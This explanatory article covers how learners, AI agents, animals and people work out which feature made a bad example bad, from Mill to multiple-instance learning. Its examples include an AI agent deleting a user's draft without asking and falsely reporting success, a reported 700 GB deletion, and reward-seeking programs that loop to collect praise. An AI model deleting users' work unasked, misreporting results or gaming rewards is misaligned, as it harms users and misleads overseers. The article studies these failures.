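# Which feature makes a negative example forbidden: attributing the fault in a bad demonstration

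## Why does one bad example not say what is forbidden?

A negative example is an example that someone gives to a learner as one not to follow. Parents and animal trainers use them, and so do the engineers who train AI systems. The engineers gather records of what a system did, mark some good and some bad, and adjust the system so that it does less of what they marked bad. But a bad example usually differs from the good ones in many ways, and the learner has to infer which difference was the reason for the mark. Philosophers of science studied a general form of this inference in the nineteenth century, and AI researchers took it up around 1960. It has become a practical problem now that AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and can go wrong at many points.

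An AI agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer and read the results. Suppose a user asks one to free some disk space, and it takes twelve steps. At step 4 it misreads a file's date and mistakes a recent file for an old one. At step 7 it deletes that file, the user's draft, without asking. At step 9 it tries to restore the draft and fails. At step 12 it reports success. The other eight steps are routine, such as listing folders and measuring their sizes. A reviewer then labels the run "bad".

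The full sequence of steps that an agent or a reasoning model takes on one task is a trajectory, and one verdict on the whole of it is a trajectory-level label. (A step-level label is a verdict on a single step.) Here are some prohibitions that fit this trajectory-level label equally well:

- Do not delete a file without asking.
- Do not delete anything a user wrote.
- Do not delete files at all.
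- Do not act on a file's date without checking it twice.
- Do not try to restore a file after deleting it.
- Do not report success when something has gone wrong.
- Do not use more than eleven steps.

A person immediately rules out the last of these, and probably the fifth too, since trying to restore the draft was the most considerate thing the agent did. But that judgement comes from what the person already knows about files and their owners, since nothing in the label supports it.

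In real cases, it is harder to tell which feature was at fault. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a week's work in August 2026. He had asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a script to clear away temporary files left by other agents, but the clean-up deleted 700 GB of his own data. A learner could attribute the fault to several parts of this history. When the model proposed checking for running agents before deleting anything, Guillemot complained that the code was far too complicated. The model had also started a second copy of itself to look for dangers in the script. Anthropic's software judged the script risky and moved the work to an earlier model, Opus 4.8, which was running the safety test when a clash between variables caused the data to be deleted. The headline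 says only that the downgrade "may have contributed".

### Step, property and breadth

The label on the disk-space run doesn't show which step was at fault. It could be step 4, 7, 9 or 12, or a combination of them, since misreading a date does no harm until the agent acts on it. Researchers call the step to which they attribute a failure the decisive error. This is usually the earliest step that led to the failure, though definitions differ.

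Suppose the reviewer now marks step 7. The mark still does not identify which property of the step was wrong. Step 7 was a deletion, it was irreversible, it destroyed the user's own writing, it rested on a false belief about the file's age, and the agent had not asked. If every bad run in the learner's data combines deleting a user's work with failing to ask, these two features are confounded, meaning they occur together so often that the data cannot show which one matters, even if more runs of the same sort are added.

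A critique, a written statement of what was wrong with an output and why, can name the property at fault. But if the critique is "you did not ask", the rule might cover only drafts, all files, or every action the agent takes. An agent that reads the rule too narrowly may delete a photo album without asking, and one that reads it too broadly will ask permission even to list a folder.

### Counting the rules that fit

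Counting the possible rules shows how much the label leaves undecided. Suppose the bad run has twelve yes/no features that some accepted run lacks. These are features of the run, not its twelve steps, and one step can have several. Feature 3 is that the agent destroyed something the user had made, and feature 12 is that it acted without asking. The rest include the misread date, the failed restoration and the report of success. Each rule specifies a combination of these features and forbids any run that has every feature in that combination.

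Each of the 12 features is either in the combination or out of it, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. The empty combination would forbid every run, including the accepted one. The other 4,095 forbid the bad run and permit the accepted one, so they all fit both runs.

A second accepted run has features 1 to 11 and lacks only the twelfth. The agent misreads the date as before, but it asks about the draft and the user tells it to go ahead. The user later changes their mind, the attempt to restore the draft fails, and the agent reports that it successfully freed the space. Any rule built only from features 1 to 11 would forbid this run, so all 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 of those rules are wrong. The remaining 2,048 rules all contain feature 12.

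The original bad run is a near miss of this second accepted run, meaning a negative example that differs from an accepted one in a single respect. The near miss shows that feature 12 is necessary for the fault, but not that it is sufficient. The 2,048 surviving rules include "Never act without asking", "Never destroy a user's work without asking", and some that are absurd.

Two more examples can identify the rule. First, suppose the agent overwrites a user's spreadsheet without asking during an unrelated job, with none of the other ten features present, and the reviewer labels that run bad. The rule can now include only features 3 and 12, which leaves two candidates. Then suppose the agent empties a cache without asking, so that the run has feature 12 alone. If the reviewer rejects this run, the rule is "never act without asking", and if the reviewer accepts it, the rule forbids only runs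 that have both features.

| Examples so far | Rules left, any combination | Rules left, single feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Bad run with all 12 features, accepted run with none | 4,095 | 12 |
| Add an accepted run with features 1 to 11 | 2,048 | 1 |
| Add a bad run with only features 3 and 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Add an accepted run with only feature 12 | 1 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows a learner that assumes from the start that a single feature makes a run bad. The near miss is enough for this learner to settle on a rule, since only feature 12 remains a candidate after it. The assumption is attractive because it greatly reduces the number of examples needed, but it is wrong in this example. The learner settles on "never act without asking", asks the user about caches unnecessarily, and discovers the mistake only when an accepted run contradicts its one remaining rule.

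The spreadsheet run was a lucky find, because it would have eliminated only two of the 2,048 rules if the reviewer had accepted it. A more dependable method is to remove one of the other eleven features at a time from the original bad run. If the reviewer accepts the altered run, the removed feature belongs in the rule; otherwise it doesn't. Each answer halves the number of remaining rules, so eleven answers reduce 2,048 to one. No other choice of examples is guaranteed to finish sooner, because no yes/no answer is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining rules.

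The reasoning so far assumes that a rule joins its features with "and". But if destroying work without asking and making a false report are each bad alone, removing either one still leaves a bad run, and a learner who expects an "and" rule will wrongly rule out both. If any rule is possible, so that each of the 4,096 possible sets of features can be separately good or bad, the first two labelled runs leave 2⁴⁰⁹⁴ possible rules. No realistic number of examples could narrow these to one, so a learner needs assumptions about what rules are like to reach a definite answer.

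### Differences and near misses

John Stuart Mill described the reasoning behind the near miss in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, first published in 1843, and named it the method of difference. The method compares a case in which something happens with a case in which it does not. If the cases differ in only one circumstance, which is present only in the first, that circumstance is the effect, the cause, or "an indispensable part of the cause". For example, if circumstances A, B and C produce an effect that B and C do not, the cause is "either A alone, or A in conjunction with some of the other circumstances". A may therefore be necessary without being sufficient, which is also why 2,048 rules remained.

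Mill also described a weaker procedure, the method of agreement, which looks for what several cases of the same effect have in common. The bad spreadsheet run allowed this kind of comparison. It shared only two features with the first bad run, so the other ten could not be essential. Mill warned that agreement alone can reveal regularities but not show whether they are causes. Sometimes, though, an experimenter has few alternatives. To learn which property of Iceland spar makes it split light into two rays, an experimenter would want a second substance that matches the spar in all properties but one, and no such substance turns up.

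Mill held that nature very seldom supplies pairs of cases that differ in only one way, but that an experimenter can make them by changing one thing quickly and keeping the rest still. Ordinary logs of agents' work are closer to nature, because several features change together. If the agent asks at step 7 and the user refuses, for example, the failed restoration disappears too, and the report of success becomes true. Software does allow controlled experiments. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on training language models, sets out what one requires: restoring the exact state before a step, running the original action and an alternative from there, keeping everything downstream under the same procedure, and averaging the difference in results. For the deletion, this would mean restoring the disk and the agent to their condition before step 7. An engineer could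 then learn what the step contributed compared with that alternative. To isolate a property of the step, the alternative has to differ in that property alone.

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, Patrick Winston (1970) built near misses into a learning program. The program described scenes of toy blocks as networks of objects and relations such as "supports" and "touches". A teacher showed it two upright blocks with a third lying across them and labelled the scene an arch. In the next scene the uprights touched, and the teacher labelled it not an arch. The program compared the two descriptions, found the contact, and recorded that the uprights of an arch must not touch. A third scene, also not an arch, lacked the support relations, so the program made support a requirement. The teacher then showed it an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick,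 and the program widened its description of the top block to "prism", the smallest class in its memory that contained both shapes.

Winston admitted only near misses as negative examples. If a rejected scene had differed from the current description in several ways, the program would have had no basis for choosing which difference explained the rejection. The method worked because a teacher who already knew what an arch was picked the scenes, and it depended on the vocabulary that Winston had supplied. Pushing two blocks together changes many things in a picture, and it counts as one difference only in a description that has a word for contact. The program also turned each difference directly into a requirement, which is the single-feature assumption again. That works for arches, because touching uprights disqualify a structure whatever else is true of it, but the rule about the user's draft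 did not forbid a feature regardless of the others.

### Credit and blame among many steps

Marvin Minsky, who later supervised Winston's thesis, had meanwhile given the question about steps its usual name, credit assignment, which means working out how much each part of a process contributed to its result. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), he considered a program that learns chess from wins and losses. Each result follows from a vast number of internal decisions, and the program must divide the credit among them. Minsky thought that dividing it equally worked only where the decisions were sufficiently independent of one another, and that systems of that kind were weak at solving problems. He agreed with Allen Newell, another early AI researcher, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" held enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. Newell's remedy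 was to break the game into subgoals and judge each of those.

As a cautionary example, Minsky described a program by Friedberg that tried to write other programs. It produced 64 instructions at random, ran them on a very simple task such as combining two bits, and after a success made each instruction involved more likely to recur in the same position. It learned to solve a few trivial problems, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. One of Minsky's explanations was that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, so rewarding each instruction separately does not work well. Blaming each feature separately has the same problem when a fault needs two features at once.

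Most current work on credit assignment in language models concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score, and is trained to make the choices that led to high scores more likely and those that led to low scores less likely. Training adjusts the policy, the system's rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen so far. In a language model, the policy is effectively the probabilities of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The score can come from an automatic check or from a reward model, which engineers train to score outputs as people or a checker would. A process reward model scores each step instead of only the result. Many methods turn scores into advantages, which are estimates of how much better or worse than average an action or output is. Engineers can also train on preference pairs, each made of two responses to the same prompt,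 one marked chosen and the other rejected. A separate body of theory, multiple-instance learning, covers learning from labels on groups of items when the items themselves are unlabelled.

Minsky's difficulty has grown as tasks have become longer. Zhang puts agents' trajectories at ten to more than a hundred turns, and cites one software-repair set-up in which they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. When a training method applies one result to the whole trajectory, a wrong call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Even once the faulty turn is found, it may be unclear which tokens within it mattered.

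Engineers can sometimes avoid the inference by deciding in advance which feature to reward. In its safety documentation for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. The company had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. So during reinforcement learning it had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and it rewarded the model for not reverting them. Because the engineers chose the one property that the reward depends on, the model does not have to infer it from a verdict on the entire run. The reward does not settle how broadly the lesson applies, for instance whether it covers an old draft that nobody has touched during the session.

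## How do animals and people settle which feature to blame?

Animals face the same ambiguity. A rat that falls ill has recently tasted, smelled, seen and heard many things, and it has to learn which of them to avoid. Psychologists study which ones it picks by presenting several cues together, following them with something unpleasant, and later testing each cue alone. Their results show that animals expect certain kinds of cue to go with certain kinds of harm. Cues also compete, so an animal that already has a good predictor of the harm may learn little about a new one. Both tendencies can lead an animal to blame the wrong cue.

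### Taste, light and noise

The best-known evidence for such expectations came from research on radiation. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, recounts that John Garcia was looking for biological effects of low doses and found hardly any, except that the rats drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber, though not from the glass bottles in their home cages. Garcia suspected that the water tasted slightly different. When he flavoured the water in the chamber with saccharin, the rats' drinking fell sharply, because they attributed the effects of the radiation to the harmless saccharin.

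Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, then tested whether any other cue would have worked as well. Their rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and licking the spout also set off a light and a noise, so the taste, light and noise always occurred together. After drinking, some rats were made ill by radiation or a lithium injection, and others were shocked on the feet. After several rounds, the experimenters tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

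The rats seem to have been prepared to connect tastes with illness, and lights and noises with pain from outside. Both groups had met the same combination of cues, so the combination cannot explain why they blamed different parts of it. Taste also cannot simply have been the more noticeable cue, because then the shocked rats would have avoided it too. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, and that he and his colleagues then got the same result with the taste and size of food pellets.

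The original experiment had no control groups, so illness might have made the rats wary of any taste for a while, and shock might have made them wary of any light or noise, without their having learned a connection. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but soon wear off. They then gave rats a single training trial, in which either a light or the taste of saccharin came before either illness or shock. A day later each rat received the other harm, with no cue before it, so that all of them had experienced both. Four days after that, the rats still avoided only the taste that had come before illness and the light that had come before shock. Domjan's laboratory found a similar pattern in rats one day old, using the feel of cardboard in place of light and noise, so the expectation needs little or no experience after birth. The evidence is good but comes from few laboratories,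 and Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies that make the full comparison.

People also rely on expectations when they rule out the number of steps as the fault in the disk-space run. Expectations help when they fit the situation, but they misled Garcia's irradiated rats, which avoided a flavor they had drunk although the radiation had made them sick.

### Blocking and overshadowing

Past experience with one cue can also determine what an animal learns about another. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) trained rats to press a bar for food, then played a noise or turned on a light for three minutes, ending with a brief shock. A frightened rat stops pressing, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue made no difference, and 0 means the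 rat stopped pressing.

| Training before the test | Ratio when the light came on alone |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Noise alone, 24 trials | 0.44 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then noise and light together with a stronger shock, 8 trials | 0.14 |

The first two groups had the same eight pairings of light and shock. The first group feared the light, but the second reacted to it no more than rats that had never been shocked after a light. Training with the noise had blocked learning about the light.

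Kamin's data ruled out his first explanation, that the rats failed to notice the light. When the light first joined the noise, the median ratio across 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so the rats had noticed a change. When no shock followed the combination, they quickly learned that it was safe. He concluded that an animal may learn about a cue only when what follows it is a surprise. After sixteen trials the noise already predicted the shock, so the shock was no surprise when the light was added. When Kamin made the shock stronger, it surprised the rats again, and they learned to fear the light. Rats that received the stronger shock from the beginning still showed blocking, so the shock's strength alone did not explain why the others learned.

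A related effect, overshadowing, needs no earlier training. When Kamin trained rats with the light and a faint noise together, the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise, although rats can learn to fear the faint noise when it comes alone. With a louder noise, the rats learned to fear both. Kamin suggested that overshadowing is a form of blocking, because the rats learn about the light faster, so it already predicts the shock before they have learned much about the noise. In support of this, overshadowing disappeared when he used a shock strong enough for the rats to learn about every cue quickly.

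Cues compete with the surroundings as well. Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, reported that a tone caused no fear in rats if shocks were equally likely with and without it. If shocks were as likely as before during the tone but never came at other times, the tone caused substantial fear. Fear therefore depended on more than how often tone and shock coincided. The time without the tone served as a comparison, much as accepted runs do for a learner trying to explain a rejected one.

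### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea of surprise into a formula. After each trial, the strength V of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V measures how strongly the animal expects the harm from that cue. ΣV is the sum of V over all the cues present, and λ is the largest total the harm can support, or zero if no harm comes. The bracketed term is therefore the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the animal expected. The rate α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the harm.

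In this example, λ = 1 and αβ = 0.25 for both the noise and the light. If both are new, ΣV is 0 on the first trial and each cue gains 0.25. ΣV is now 0.5, so on the second trial each gains 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and on the third 0.0625. After eight trials each has a strength of 0.498. They share the blame equally, and neither will ever pass 0.5.

Now suppose the noise has first had sixteen trials alone, which raise its strength to 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 0.99. When the light is added, the prediction error is only 0.01, and the light gains 0.0025 on the first trial. After eight trials with both, the light's strength is about 0.005, a hundredth of what it was without the earlier training.

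The formula also fits Kamin's other results, including overshadowing. If the stronger shock raises λ to 1.5, the noise leaves 0.51 unexplained and the light eventually gains half of that. Overshadowing occurs if αβ is 0.4 for the light and 0.1 for a faint noise, because the light always gains four times as much and the two end up at 0.8 and 0.2. Rescorla's result with the tone follows if the cage counts as a cue, because shocks without the tone strengthen the cage.

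However, the rule cannot explain the experiment with flavoured water. Since α depends only on the cue and β only on the harm, the cue with the larger α should get more of the blame whether the harm is illness or shock. The rule could reproduce the reversal only if each pair of cue and harm had its own learning rate, or if some cues started with a strength above zero for a particular harm.

A learner that followed this rule could easily misjudge the disk-space run. If many earlier rejected runs had taught it to expect rejection from a misread date alone, the misread date would fully account for the new label, and the learner would not blame the unapproved deletion.

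The rule also works poorly when a fault requires two features at once. Suppose reviewers reject runs that both destroy a user's work and act without asking, but accept runs with only one of these features, and the learner sees all three kinds equally often. If it learns in small steps, the strength of each feature settles near 1/3. The learner's prediction of rejection is then about 2/3 when both features are present, though it should be 1, and about 1/3 when only one is present, though it should be 0. It ranks the runs correctly but still assigns some blame to the accepted ones. Treating the combination as an additional cue solves the problem, but gives the learner many more cues to consider.

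### How reliable is blocking?

Researchers have reported blocking in people, rabbits, honeybees and snails, and explaining it became a standard test for theories of learning. But in 2016 Maes, Boddez and colleagues, in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, described fifteen experiments with rats and mice that failed to produce a dependable effect. These were all the animal studies of blocking that the senior author had run or supervised since 2004, except for two early ones that had also failed but whose details were lost. In the last experiment they copied a published procedure exactly and used enough animals to expect a clear result, but still found no blocking. They suggested that journals' preference for positive findings had made the effect look more robust than it is.

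In a 2018 commentary, Soto objected that current theory predicts blocking for cues from different senses, such as a light and a noise, and that ten of the fifteen experiments had used cues from the same sense. Maes's group replied in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that researchers do not understand well enough when blocking occurs. Soto's objection can explain only some of the results. Four of the other five experiments were the mouse experiments, which all combined a light with a tone. Two of these showed a difference in the expected direction, but neither difference was statistically significant.

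Overshadowing is also inconsistent. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite experiments in which it weakened with longer training, longer cues, shorter gaps between trials, or a looser connection between cue and shock. They note that researchers do not always agree on which conditions matter. A cue already linked to an outcome can evidently keep a new cue from being blamed for it, but the theory does not yet reliably explain when this happens.

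### Rewards and punishments as messages

When a person hands out a reward or punishment, the learner has a further source of evidence, because the person had a reason. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that human learners make use of this. A pigeon that receives food from a trainer cannot easily tell whether the food was for walking towards the hopper or for flapping its wings three seconds earlier, and early experimenters saw animals repeat useless movements that had happened to come before a reward. A child can ask why the reward or punishment came. In one of the paper's examples, a mother punishes her toddler for climbing onto a chair. From the chair he could reach the kitchen counter, and on the counter lies a shiny object that she knows is a butcher's knife. If he considers what the chair was leading to, he can work out that climbing onto the counter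 and playing with the object are also wrong. The refrigerator was there too, but it had no part in his plan. (How broad a rule he should take from this is a further inference.)

This account assumes that people give rewards and punishments as messages. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this assumption in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) by asking people to train virtual dogs. Each dog had to walk four steps along a garden path to a house without entering the flowerbeds. After each step, the teacher chose a response on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats).

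The two ways of using feedback give different results when a learner can go in circles. A dog might walk three steps along the path, turn into the garden, cross it and come out where it started. A teacher who marks each step as right or wrong will reward the three steps on the path and the step out of the garden, and punish only the two steps in the flowerbeds, so the dog gains more than it loses on every lap. In the first experiment this loop earned an average of 1.20 points, and 36 of the 39 teachers gave feedback that produced a net gain on at least one such loop, judging by their own answers about what a dog would prefer.

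The researchers then had people train two kinds of learning program. One treated feedback as reward and looked for the actions that would earn the most over time. The other treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted. In its simplest version, this second program started with 2,592 possible target behaviours and gave more weight to those that best explained each of the teacher's responses. A learner might narrow down the rules that fit a rejected run in much the same way.

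Teachers successfully trained the programs that looked for the teacher's intention. The reward-seeking programs learned to stay on the path, but in the first version of this experiment, with 180 teachers, none of the four kinds reliably learned to enter the house. Instead, they walked back and forth collecting praise. The teachers had praised steps to show the way to the house, but the programs treated the steps themselves as the behavior to repeat. Better planning made the problem worse because it helped the programs find loops that gave a net reward. Every kind of program could learn the task, however, from simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished wrong turns.

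The human teachers did not correct the problem by praising reward-seeking programs less for intermediate steps, even as the programs exploited that praise. The pattern was similar when the virtual learner was a child. In another experiment, where the dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of what the teacher did, people reduced their rewards over time. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the average net reward from the six-step loop was no longer clearly above zero, although people still praised single correct steps.

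Reading feedback as a message still leaves some ambiguity, because teachers mean different things by it. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 teachers roughly followed the rule of rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any part of the path, even when it was walking away from the house. They used praise to mean that a step was allowed, so a learner would misunderstand them if it took praise to mean "this is the right next step".

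These experiments mainly show how people teach. Sarin, Ho and colleagues studied how people understand punishment, and found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that conveys a message but causes the offender no loss to work as well as one that causes a loss. Earlier research by Meyer, which Ho and colleagues discuss in their 2019 paper, shows how much the message depends on what the learner believes about the teacher. When people thought the teacher did not know their ability, they took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. When they thought the teacher did know it, they took praise as a sign that the teacher expected little of them, and criticism as a sign that the teacher thought they could do better.

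## How can the bad step be found from labels on whole trajectories?

The people who trained virtual dogs responded to every step, but a reviewer of AI agents usually gives one verdict on a whole run. The learner must work out from many such verdicts which kinds of step are bad. The standard formal model of this problem is multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of items, called bags, and a bag is bad if and only if at least one of its items is bad. If each run is a bag and its steps are the items, an accepted run shows that all of its steps are acceptable, while a rejected run shows only that at least one step is not.

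### Keys and molecules

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, introduced the problem with a story about a locksmith who wants to know what shape of key opens a supply room. Each staff member hands over a key chain that includes a working key but doesn't say which key it is, and the locksmith can't try the keys in the door. The locksmith therefore has to look for a shape that occurs on every chain. Key chains from people at other businesses would also help, because none of their keys opens the door.

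The real application was drug design. A drug molecule works by binding to a pocket in a much larger molecule, so it needs the right shape to fit. But a molecule can take many shapes as some of its bonds rotate, and a test shows only whether at least one of them worked. Each molecule is therefore a bag of shapes, labeled active if at least one shape works and inactive if none does.

Dietterich and colleagues tried several algorithms on two sets of 92 and 102 molecules, which people had judged musky or not. They described each shape a molecule could take by 166 measurements, mostly distances from a central point to the molecule's surface. Each rule put upper and lower limits on some of these measurements. The best algorithm looked for the tightest limits that admitted at least one shape of every musky molecule and no shape of any other, then loosened them a little. It classified 89% of the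 molecules correctly. Algorithms that treated every shape of a musky molecule as if it produced the smell did very poorly.

In these examples one item is enough to make a molecule active, while in the disk-space example one step is enough to make a run bad. Foulds and Frank (2010) point out in *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions* that the assumption is asymmetric, so swapping the labels changes its meaning. A learner built on the assumption that one good step makes a whole run acceptable would produce very different conclusions from the same verdicts.

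### Narrowing down the steps

Suppose a reviewer rejects a run with steps A, B and C. Any of the three could be bad, alone or with others, which gives seven possibilities. Two accepted runs are enough to identify the bad step:

| Runs so far | Possible sets of bad steps | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected run {A, B, C} | A; B; C; A and B; A and C; B and C; all three | 7 |
| Add accepted run {A, D} | B; C; B and C | 3 |
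| Add accepted run {B, E} | C | 1 |

The disk-space run has twelve steps, so there are 4,095 possible sets of bad steps, as with the twelve features earlier. Eight of the steps are routine and also occur in accepted runs, which leaves 15 possible sets made up of steps 4, 7, 9 and 12. If the reviewer accepts another run in which the agent misreads a date but asks before deleting anything, then the misreading in step 4 is acceptable and seven sets remain. An accepted run in which the agent tries and fails to recover a file would rule out step 9, leaving the deletion, the false report, or both. The learner can tell which only from a run that contains one without the other.

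Accepted runs provide most of the information about which steps are bad. If all twelve steps in a run are unfamiliar, there are 4,096 possible patterns of good and bad steps. Rejecting the run rules out only the pattern in which every step is good, while accepting it rules out every other pattern.

The method requires the learner to recognise the same step in different runs. The agent can delete this draft only once, so the learner has to describe the step more generally, for example as "deletes a user's file without asking". Such a description can combine several properties, so the method can handle a rule against destroying a user's work without permission, as long as the destruction and the lack of permission are properties of the same step.

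### Safe and unsafe paths

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, used the same logic to learn which areas a robot must avoid. They divided the space into cells and gave each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every labelled path then adds a constraint:

- For each safe path, the sum of O(z) over its cells is 0.
- For each unsafe path, the sum of O(z) over its cells is at least 1.

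A solver can look for unsafe areas that satisfy all of these constraints. To test whether a particular cell must be unsafe, Chou and colleagues set it to safe and check whether any solution remains.

An expert demonstrates only safe paths, so the researchers had to infer the unsafe ones. They assumed that the expert takes the best route the rules allow, which might mean the shortest. Any better route that the robot could physically follow must then break a rule. Similarly, if people always walk around a lawn, a stranger may conclude that walking across it is forbidden.

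They demonstrated the method on a grid of 25 cells, which has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe areas. The numbers that remained after each demonstration were:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using safe paths only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using safe and inferred unsafe paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The four safe paths covered 17 cells and left eight uncertain, so there were 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of safe and unsafe cells. The inferred unsafe paths reduced these to three, which differ only in whether the first, the second, or both of two cells are unsafe. No further demonstration can show which possibility is correct, because no task produces a more efficient path that tests one of these cells without the other. The learner had the same difficulty with the deletion and the false report.

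A better test is to change a safe path at a single point, where the robot's movements allow it. If the new path is unsafe, the new point must be the reason. This is a near miss, like the scenes with which Winston taught his program about arches, and it can halve the number of possibilities.

Chou and colleagues also proved that a learner can be certain only about the outer edge of an unsafe area. A robot that moves a limited distance at each step must cross the edge to reach the interior, so the edge could always explain why the path was unsafe. Similarly, an early error in a run can hide later ones.

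The inference about lower-cost routes depends on knowing the expert's costs and trusting the expert to keep them low. When people steered a simulated car, the researchers allowed for imperfect driving by treating a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90% of the human's. Above that threshold, they treated a path as less likely to be unsafe the closer its cost was to the human's. An administrator's habits are harder to interpret because someone who asks before deleting a draft, when deleting it immediately would be quicker, may be following a rule or just being polite.

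### Steps that occur together

Exact elimination works when there are few kinds of step and every label is right. For larger problems, Blum and Kalai's *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* turns multiple-instance learning into a more familiar problem, learning from labels that are sometimes wrong, but only in one direction. The method picks one step at random from each run and gives it the run's label. A bad step always gets the label "bad", because it makes its run bad. A good step gets the label "bad" only when some other step in the run is at fault.

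Suppose runs have twelve steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being bad, and every step in a run gets the label "bad" if any of them is bad. A good step then gets the wrong label if any of the other eleven is bad, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. Over many runs, bad kinds of step get the label "bad" every time and good kinds get it about 43% of the time, so a learner can tell them apart. Any method that tolerates this one-sided noise can therefore learn from labels on whole runs.

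The calculation assumes that the steps in a run are independent, but an agent tries to restore a file only after losing it. If agents try to restore files only after forbidden deletions, restoring gets the label "bad" as often as deleting does, so the two are confounded.

Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, call the independence assumption "very limiting". Without assuming independence, they proved that the number of labelled bags a learner needs grows only logarithmically with bag size. Doubling the length of the runs therefore adds only a little to the number of labelled runs needed, although longer runs can weaken the evidence in other ways.

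However, this guarantee covers only predictions about whole bags. In Sabato and Tishby's counterexample for items, every bag contains one bad item and one good item, so every bag is bad and the labels don't distinguish the two items. A learner could therefore predict perfectly which disk-space runs a reviewer will reject while wrongly attributing the rejections to the attempt to restore the draft.

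### Finding the first error in a chain of reasoning

Labels on whole trajectories are plentiful in mathematics because a program can check whether a language model's final answer is right. Training a process reward model usually requires people to mark individual steps, which is expensive. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained such a model from final answers alone by treating the task as multiple-instance learning.

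They made one important change to the model, which was to use prefixes of the solution as the items (the first step, the first two steps, and so on up to the complete solution). They did this because steps after an error build on it, which makes it unclear whether a later step is right or wrong in itself. A prefix is bad if it contains an error anywhere, so every longer prefix is bad too, and the first bad prefix ends with the earliest error.

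The obvious way to train such a model is max pooling. The model gives each prefix a probability of being bad, and training compares the highest probability with the label on the whole solution. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the model's ability to locate errors improved at first and then collapsed. On wrong solutions, its predictions stayed close to zero until the last prefix and then rose sharply. The last prefix is the whole solution, so the model could match every label by judging that prefix alone, and it had learned to check final answers instead of locating errors.

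Their remedy was to combine the predictions p₁ to p_T in a weighted sum:

combined prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Every prefix gets some weight, and prefixes with a higher predicted probability of being bad get more. The temperature α controls how much more. The weighted sum approaches the highest prediction as α approaches zero, and the plain average as α becomes very large.

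The table shows the effect for a twelve-step run whose only error is in step 7. It gives the combined prediction for three ways of judging the prefixes, with a bad prefix scored 1 and a good one 0.

| Prefixes judged bad | Highest prediction | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 only | 1 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 7 to 12 (correct) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

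Training pushes the combined prediction for a rejected run towards 1. With max pooling, all three judgements achieve this, so training on rejected runs doesn't favour the one that locates the error. With α = 1, judging only the last prefix bad leaves the prediction far from 1, the correct judgement brings it much closer, and judging every prefix bad brings it closest. Accepted runs have to keep the model from judging every prefix bad, because training on them penalises high probabilities for prefixes that contain no error.

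For this to work, Jia and colleagues assume that no group of good prefixes appears in bad solutions more than some fixed number of times as often as in good ones, so each kind of good prefix must sometimes lead to an accepted solution. Under this assumption, if α is small enough, only the true labels minimise the expected error in predicting verdicts. The proof does not guarantee that training will find this minimum. A very small α also brings back some of the trouble with max pooling, because nearly all of the training signal goes to a single prefix.

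The researchers trained on 445,000 solutions and tested the result on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first error. Its F1 score combines two rates, how often a model locates the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one. For the larger of two base models, which has 7 billion parameters, the results in percent were:

| Problems, from easiest to hardest | First error located | Sound solutions accepted | F1 | Best F1 among five rival methods |
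|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.2 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 60.6 |
| MATH | 33.4 | 90.6 | 48.7 | 43.9 |
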